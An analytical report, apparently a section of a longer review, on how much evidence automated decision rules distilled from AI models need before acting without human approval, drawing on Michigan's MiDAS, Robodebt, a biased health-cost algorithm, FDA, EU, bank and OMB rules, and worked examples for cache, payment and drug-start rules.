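Local testing matters more as hospitals build their own tools and use them to direct care. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 41% of 2,203 hospitals used AI to recommend treatments in 2025. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 55% used at least some models they had developed themselves. No vendor has tested these models, so the hospital has to produce all the evidence itself.

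### What pipelines do in place of each stage

These surveys cover prediction models and devices in general, and none counts pipelines that turn a model into a rule. Published rule-writing systems show which shortcuts are available at each stage. The table gives an example of each shortcut but cannot show how common it is.

| Stage in medicine | Common substitute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Show that clinicians need a rule | Start from a dataset that already has labels | 60 of the 169 kidney-disease studies used the same 400 patient records or a copy of them |
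| Derive the rule, judging outcomes without knowledge of the predictors | Take outcomes from existing records or from a model's labels | AgentScore predicted a kidney diagnosis from the blood test behind it |
| Validate the whole building procedure internally | Test only the last step on held-out cases | The founder-screening system filtered its rules on all 4,500 founders, then cross-validated the weights |
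| Validate prospectively on similar new patients | Stop at the held-out score | None of the 169 kidney-disease studies tested its model on patients from a later period |
| Validate broadly in varied settings | Use one or two other existing datasets | AgentScore's checklists went to one other hospital and one other registry |
| Run the rule silently on live cases | Replay old cases in a simulator | Researchers tested evolved caching rules on recordings of past activity |
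| Compare outcomes with and without the rule | Ask users whether they like the rule | 18 clinicians compared the layout and wording of AgentScore's checklists |
| Monitor the rule and repair it | Generate a new rule | Dwivedula and colleagues propose doing this automatically when conditions change |

No single pipeline takes every shortcut. AgentScore validated its whole building procedure, and Google measured its scheduling rule in production.

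### Why the later stages drop out

Machine-learning studies usually end with a held-out score. Researchers test methods on a shared dataset and judge the one with the highest score to be the best. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it encourages readers to treat the highest score as a forecast of how a model will perform in a clinic.

Reusing one small dataset makes the highest scores especially misleading. Suppose 60 teams each build a model with a true accuracy of 95% and test it on 120 of the 400 kidney patients. The chance that a given team sees no more than one error is

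0.95¹²⁰ + 120 × 0.05 × 0.95¹¹⁹ = 1.6%.

If the results were independent, the chance of at least one of the 60 teams reporting accuracy above 99% would be 1 − 0.984⁶⁰, or about 61%. The real test sets overlap, so the figure would differ, but some near-perfect scores would appear even if no team had a near-perfect model.

Validating a rule also takes far more resources than producing one, which favours stopping early. An AgentScore run costs about a dollar and takes under an hour, whereas the derivation, validation and trial of the Canadian C-Spine Rule involved about 29,000 patients. A developer who can replace a rule every week has little reason to spend a year testing one version. Skipping that testing can be sensible for a caching rule, because errors do little harm and the next version soon corrects them, but each new version of a rule that withholds treatment exposes more patients to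 an untested procedure.

Outcome data are often missing too. Predicting kidney failure five years ahead requires records that cover those five years, whereas recognising existing disease requires data from only one visit. This probably explains much of the gap between the 122 studies that classified patients and the 46 that made predictions. Developers who have no outcome data may settle for labels written by a model.

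The last cause is a lack of responsibility for the later stages, although the hospital survey complicates this explanation. Only 3% of the hospitals said that none of the listed groups was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and 74% named more than one group. Yet 29% could not say that they had checked most of their models for accuracy. Naming a group evidently does not guarantee that it has the staff, data or time to evaluate the models.

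The larger gap is between organisations. A researcher's job often ends with publication, and a vendor may leave local testing to its customers, as Epic does when it advises hospitals to validate its models. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that financial incentives also discourage testing. Investors reward start-ups for FDA authorisation, and insurers may pay for an authorised device whether or not it improves health, so a costly trial brings its developer little return. They did not measure how much each of these incentives matters.

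### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, the US state of Michigan used a program called MiDAS to decide whether unemployment claims were fraudulent and to set penalties. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, a positive predictive value of 7%.

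The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) puts the total at roughly 50,000 fraud determination cases and 40,000 people. The computer decided more than 20,000 of the cases alone, and staff had some involvement in about 28,000. The agency ended automatic decisions in August 2015 and returned decision-making to trained staff. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) announced refunds of more than $20.8 million.

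Investigating 20 random findings before sending any notices would probably have exposed the problem. If 93% of findings were wrong, the agency would have expected to find 18 or 19 errors. It would have needed to speak to claimants and employers, since a reviewer using the same faulty records might have reached the same conclusion. A wrong fraud finding also does not always mean the person was entitled to the money, because people can be overpaid through an honest mistake.

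Once the system was running, the agency depended on accused people to report its errors, and many had trouble doing so. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the state's Auditor General concluded the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud. The station had found innocent people who were fined tens of thousands of dollars. Claimants who sued the agency said that the system had sent questions to online accounts they no longer used, then treated their lack of response as grounds for a fraud finding. Counting only successful appeals would therefore have missed many of the errors.

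### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a rule that fits on one line. Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often give only a total for a longer period. For a full year's earnings, the scheme estimated

fortnightly income = annual income / 26.

Suppose a casual worker earns A$26,000 from July to December, then has no work and claims benefits from January to June. The worker correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. The formula assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight of the year, so the worker appears to have hidden A$13,000. The estimate is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

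Before Robodebt, staff usually investigated a mismatch between tax and benefit records, for example by asking an employer for payslips. The scheme shifted this work to the recipients. If they did not provide details of their past earnings, the system could calculate a debt from their average earnings, a calculation that had mostly led to further inquiry before.

The department could have tested the formula cheaply on old cases in which staff had already obtained the real payslips. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated complaints about the scheme and reported in 2017 that the department had not modelled how many debts it was likely to overstate. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the unlawful demands totalled more than A$1.7 billion and affected about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

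Missing validation was only part of the failure. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages in this way would not comply with the law. Officials went ahead and kept the scheme running for years despite criticism. A validation study would have helped only if someone with the power to stop the scheme had acted on the result.

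Neither the Michigan system nor Robodebt used a rule distilled from an AI model, so they provide no evidence on how often distilled rules are wrong. They are relevant because one mistake in automated use can affect thousands of people before an organisation corrects it. They also weaken the argument that a readable rule is safe, since anyone could have read Robodebt's formula and seen that it would fail for casual workers. A rule fitted to real payslips might have avoided the averaging error, but a model asked to write a rule from the tax records alone might have proposed the same formula.

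### Cost as a stand-in for need

A widely used American algorithm was closer to a distilled rule, because hospitals applied fixed cut-offs to a predictive model's scores. They used it to choose patients with complex needs for a programme of extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their physician for consideration.

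The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of need. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores than their health justified. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

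The usual tests of discrimination and calibration would not have revealed the error, because the scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. External validation would also have missed it if the outcome was still cost. The manufacturer found the same bias when it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide. A new version that predicted a combination of cost and health reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84%.

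A distilled rule can carry over this error from its derivation data. AgentScore's checklists for length of stay are an example, because a long stay can reflect insurance and the availability of nursing homes as well as illness. A hospital that used such a checklist to allocate extra care could repeat the error even if the checklist passed external validation. Finding the error requires comparing the rule's choices with a direct measure of health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

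### How often untested rules do harm

These cases became known because they went badly. An untested rule that happens to work does not prompt an inquiry, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how many untested rules exist. The reviews of published models do count untested models, but they include models that were never used on patients and do not follow the ones that reach clinics, so they cannot be used to measure harm.

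Medical device recalls come closer to giving a rate, because the FDA's records cover devices with and without published evidence. Ren and colleagues found that 43 of the 903 devices had been recalled, including 7.8% of those with no clinical study (17 of 218) and 2.6% of those with one (13 of 505).

Most of that difference disappeared after adjustment for other device features. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study (95% interval 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%), so the data are compatible with no difference. The type of product mattered more, since 29 of the 43 recalls involved software combined with hardware.

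Recalls are also an imperfect sign of harm. Companies recall some devices for minor faults. An unmonitored device can also do damage without ever being recalled, which could make the least-tested devices look safer than they are.

To estimate how often untested rules do harm, researchers would need a list of rules in use, a random sample from it, and a check of each rule's decisions against what later happened. The sample would have to be fairly large. Even if none of 60 untested rules had done harm, the true share of harmful rules could still be as high as 5% (the approximate 95% upper limit given by the rule of three).

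## Standards and laws: what evidence is asked for before automated use

The evidence a developer must provide before a rule is used automatically depends on the country, the field and sometimes whether a person or a model wrote the rule. Partial lists of automated rules already exist. Most US federal agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, and large banks commonly keep inventories of their models. Few other organisations have such a duty.

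### Standards for research papers

Medical researchers have written a standard for almost every stage a rule goes through. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, replaced the 2015 TRIPOD checklist for reporting prediction models with one that covers both regression and machine learning. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, give readers questions for judging studies of these models. DECIDE-AI covers clinicians' first live use of a system, and *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints its checklist. CONSORT-AI, published as *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, covers randomised trials.

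| Stage | Standard | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation and validation | TRIPOD+AI | 27 items that a paper should report |
| Derivation and validation, judged by a reader | PROBAST+AI | 16 questions on how researchers built the model and 18 on how they tested it |
| First live use | DECIDE-AI | 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones |
| Randomised trial | CONSORT-AI | 14 items on top of the usual list for trial reports |

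These standards cover a study of a short distilled rule if the rule predicts something about patients. AgentScore's checklists count as prediction models even if they have only a few items.

Reporting standards apply to papers, so a hospital that starts using a checklist without publishing a study does not have to meet them. A paper can also satisfy all 27 items of TRIPOD+AI while describing a rule that failed external validation, because the standard covers how fully researchers report a result, not how good the result is.

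*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* examined 65 trials published after CONSORT-AI. The median trial reported 90% of the standard's items, but only 10 trials mentioned using it, and only 3 of the 52 journals endorsed or required it. Researchers often left out the version of the algorithm. If developers regenerate a rule every month, a trial report without a version number doesn't show which rule the trial tested.

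### Four sets of rules for deployment

Laws and supervisors decide which decision rules may be used automatically. In the United States, the main documents are the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, and Memorandum M-25-21 (2025), a directive to federal agencies from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The European Union has its AI Act of 2024, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended in July 2026.

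| Rules | Is a short distilled rule inside? | External validation | Proof of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Usually outside if a clinician can review its advice, inside if it acts alone | Developers should describe any validation; no minimum | Not for most devices |
| EU AI Act | Probably, if the use is on the high-risk list | Testing before release, on data that suit the setting | No |
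| Federal Reserve guidance | Probably if somebody fitted it to data, probably not if a language model wrote it from a document | Recommends tests on new and later cases | No |
| OMB memorandum | Yes, if important decisions mainly rest on it | Testing before use; no second site needed | An expected benefit, which can rest on qualitative analysis |

### Software for American clinicians

US law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's control, if it meets four conditions:

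- It does not process medical images or signals from tests and sensors.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It gives a health professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't mainly rely on the software.

How the FDA regulates the cystic fibrosis checklist depends on how a hospital uses it. If the software only writes "high risk" on a chart, it probably needs no authorisation. The FDA treats a single specific answer as a directive, which fails the third condition, but it does not intend to enforce device rules where only one answer is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. One of its examples is software that estimates the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant, which is close to what the checklist does.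 The FDA still regulates similar software that predicts a heart attack or stroke within 24 hours, because a clinician in a hurry cannot check its reasoning. If the checklist software books the transplant referral itself, nobody reviews the recommendation, and the software is a device.

A rule is not exempt from regulation just because it is short. The FDA's examples of devices include software that applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke and indicates whether to start a particular drug.

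For software it does not regulate, the FDA recommends that developers describe the data behind the rule and the results of any validation studies, so that clinicians can judge whether their patients are similar. In one of its examples, a program trained on 100,000 mammography cases from ten sites counts as a device because the clinician cannot see which inputs it used, which variables mattered or whether the development and validation data were independent. But the FDA sets no minimum standard for validation, so a developer could follow the recommendation by accurately describing a weak validation. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the FDA can withdraw its leniency towards software that gives a single answer, and that developers may therefore be expected to hold evidence that the answer is valid.

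Software that counts as a device needs FDA authorisation, but most AI devices get it by resembling an existing product rather than by showing that patients benefit. The FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). The agency's decision-support guidance, reissued three weeks later, still lists the withdrawn document as current.

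### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties, which apply to high-risk systems, are not yet in force. Legislators postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe (marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

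Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and the preamble excludes systems that only follow rules defined by people. A distilled rule probably still meets the definition, even if its developer argues that a frozen checklist infers nothing when it runs, because the preamble also counts learning from data while building the system as inference.

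The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to test them before release against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Their data must represent the people and setting the system is for, and the instructions must state its accuracy. People must be able to oversee the system and stop it, but they need not approve each decision. The Act does not require a test at a second site or a comparison with existing practice. Medical devices also need a clinical evaluation under separate European law. Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced* (2026) describes a pending proposal to move the AI requirements for devices into that law.

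A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin can generally continue without meeting them until its design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to keep an old, untested rule instead of replacing it with a better one.

### American banks

In April 2026, bank regulators replaced a 2011 framework with new guidance. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also withdrew separate documents on credit scoring and on models for detecting money laundering. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends testing models on cases outside the development sample and from later periods, comparing their outputs with real outcomes, and having independent experts challenge them. Banks should normally validate a model before using it, but can start earlier for an urgent business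 need if they limit its use or monitor it more closely.

The Federal Reserve and its partners define a model as a complex quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theory. They exclude generative and agentic AI, as well as fixed rules not based on such theory. A decision tree fitted to a neural network's outputs probably counts as a model, unless it is too simple to be "complex". A rule that a language model wrote from a policy manual probably does not count, and neither does the language model. The regulators expect a bank's own risk practices to cover such tools, but give no advice on what evidence to collect.

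Failure to follow the guidance does not by itself lead to supervisory criticism, even for models it covers. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

### American federal agencies

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) describes memoranda from the Biden and Trump administrations, each of which set minimum practices that agencies must have in place before they use AI. The current memorandum requires these practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used to detect fraud in government services or decide on medical treatment, whether or not a person reviews the output.

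OMB states that no system is too simple to count as AI, so the memorandum covers a five-line checklist distilled from a model. But it excludes systems that follow only rules defined by people. If a federal agency adopted Robodebt's averaging formula, the memorandum would not apply. It probably would apply if a language model had proposed the same formula, although the effect on people who received debt notices would be the same. The memorandum also does not bind state governments, so it would not cover Michigan's unemployment system.

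OMB requires an agency to test high-impact AI before using it, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with the existing process. Someone who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. This is the closest any of the four comes to requiring proof of benefit, but a prediction is enough to meet the requirement. OMB also wants the assessment to use target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes, which might have led a reviewer to question the use of cost as a measure of medical need.

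Agencies must generally stop using a system that does not comply. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

### Scaling evidence to the stakes

One view is that the evidence should depend on how bad a wrong decision is, how hard it is to undo, how many decisions the rule makes, and whether a person checks them. These factors combine in a rough formula:

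expected harm = cases per day × share decided wrongly × harm per wrong decision × days until someone stops the rule.

A reviewer can lower the share of wrong decisions and may notice a fault sooner. Each wrong action does less harm if staff can undo it. If a rule wrongly refuses 1% of 10,000 daily applications and nobody notices for 30 days, it makes 3,000 wrong refusals. A clerk with the same error rate who handles 20 applications a day makes six in that time.

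Five hundred such clerks would also make 3,000 errors between them, so volume alone is a weak reason to hold software to a higher standard. The stronger reason is that a rule repeats the same mistake for everyone in the same position, as Robodebt did with casual workers, while clerks make different mistakes and a colleague may correct some of them.

Existing standards and laws ask for more evidence for some uses than for others, but not always according to the harm to the people affected. The bank guidance defines model risk as adverse financial consequences and asks for more testing of models that are more important to the bank. A rule that freezes the accounts of a few poor customers could therefore count as immaterial, even if the freeze leaves them unable to buy food. The AI Act varies its requirements by field, and its high-risk list includes credit scoring but exempts the detection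 of financial fraud.

### The cost of delay

The opposing view is that demanding more evidence also does harm. The Ottawa ankle rule took three years to go from derivation to its eight-hospital trial, and meanwhile many patients had unnecessary X-rays. A rule may be out of date before its trial ends. Existing practice has often not been tested in a trial either, and in most comparisons clinicians did about as well as the rules, so it is unfair to expect a rule to be perfect.

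A calculation shows when the objection is right. Suppose a new rule has a 70% chance of preventing two deaths a month and a 30% chance of causing two a month, and a year-long trial would settle which it does. The table gives the expected avoidable deaths before people know the answer, where *L* is the number of months a harmful rule would run before somebody noticed.

| Choice | Expected avoidable deaths | If *L* is 22 months |
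|---|---|---|
| Wait for the trial, with nobody else using the rule | 0.7 × 2 × 12 | 16.8 |
| Release to everyone without a trial | 0.3 × 2 × *L* | 13.2 |
| Use the rule for a random half of patients for a year | ½ × (0.7 × 2 × 12) + ½ × (0.3 × 2 × 12) | 12.0 |

Michigan's system made automatic fraud findings for about 22 months. If harm took that long to notice, releasing the rule untested would be better than making everyone wait, so the objection has merit. But releasing it to a random half does better than either, and its advantage over untested release grows if harm takes longer to notice. With Robodebt's four-year delay, untested release would result in 28.8 deaths. The calculation favors trials in one respect, because differences in deaths are hard to detect and a year may not be enough. It also favors untested release by assuming that somebody eventually notices the harm.

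Many of the skipped tests would also have caused little delay. Checking Robodebt's formula against old payslips, or investigating 20 of Michigan's fraud findings, would have taken weeks at most, so the burden of a long trial does not justify skipping such checks.

The argument that rules go stale is strongest for rules that are easy to undo. For example, a company can approve an automatic procedure that writes and tests caching rules, and let it replace them every week. US law similarly lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a medical device along with the device itself. But if a rule that withholds treatment or starts a drug goes out of date faster than anyone can test it, that is a reason to keep a clinician in charge.

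Waiting for human approval can be dangerous. OMB gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, where requiring approval would be impractical. An agency still has to decide how to oversee such a mechanism. Since nobody can step in during the decision, the agency needs the evidence before release.

### Three invented rules

Suppose a language model has written three rules, and their owners want each to act without approval.

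| | Cache setting | Payment block | Drug start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Chooses which stored web pages to discard | Stops card payments that look fraudulent | Starts a blood thinner in hospital patients at risk of a clot |
| Cases per day | 10 million requests | 1 million payments | 20 patients |
| Typical harm | Slower pages | An honest customer cannot pay | Serious bleeding |
| Time to notice | Minutes | Hours to weeks | Weeks or longer |
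| Can staff undo it? | Yes, within minutes | Mostly, but not a missed flight | No |

The cache rule needs a replay on later recordings and unfamiliar workloads, a search for inputs that crash it or use too much memory, and a staged release with automatic rollback. A controlled experiment is cheap. If 80% of requests normally find a stored page, the number of requests needed in each group to detect a change of one percentage point is about

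16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01² = 25,600.

A release to 1% of traffic reaches that in about six hours. The company should still run it for at least a week, because requests are not independent and traffic changes over the weekend. The company doesn't need external validation if the rule runs only on its own servers. This light treatment assumes that the rule cannot show one customer's page to another, which would be much more serious than a slow page.

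The payment rule needs to be tested on consecutive payments from a later period. Suppose 1,000 of the million daily payments are fraudulent, and the rule catches 600 of them and wrongly stops 0.1% of the rest. Its positive predictive value would be 600 / (600 + 999), or 37.5%, and it would stop about 1,000 legitimate payments every day.

The bank should run the rule without acting on its flags until customers have had time to report fraud, then release it to a random group of customers. It should compare that group with other customers on fraud losses, wrongly stopped payments and the time taken to get a payment through. After release, it could keep measuring the positive predictive value by letting a random 2% of flagged payments through. That would give about 960 payments with known outcomes in 30 days, enough to estimate the value to within about three percentage points. The bank would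 have to accept about 12 more frauds a day and compensate the victims. It would also need a fast way for customers to reach a person, and stronger evidence before letting the rule freeze whole accounts. A bank in another country should validate the rule again on its own payments.

Existing laws and guidance may not require a bank to validate a distilled fraud-detection rule before automated use. The bank regulators' guidance may not cover a rule written by a language model, and the credit-scoring entry in the EU AI Act exempts fraud detection. If a US federal agency used the same rule to stop benefit payments, OMB would presume it to be high-impact.

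The drug rule needs every stage of validation. Its developers should internally validate the whole procedure used to build the rule, test the frozen rule at several hospitals with at least 100 clots in total, and then test it on recent patients at each hospital that will use it. After that, they should run it silently to check the inputs. Past records can help decide whether a trial is worthwhile, but they cannot replace one because of confounding by indication.

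The trial has to measure clots, bleeding and deaths, and researchers should record every override. If 1% of patients have a serious bleed under usual care, detecting a rise to 1.5% with 80% power takes about 7,700 patients in each group. One hospital with 20 eligible patients a day would need more than two years to enrol both groups, but ten such hospitals working together would need about 11 weeks.

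If clinicians in that trial often override the rule, the rule needs a second trial that tests automated use. Until the rule has passed, the software can alert a physician, who decides whether to start the drug. Under the FDA's guidance, an alert about a life-threatening condition is enough to make the software a medical device.
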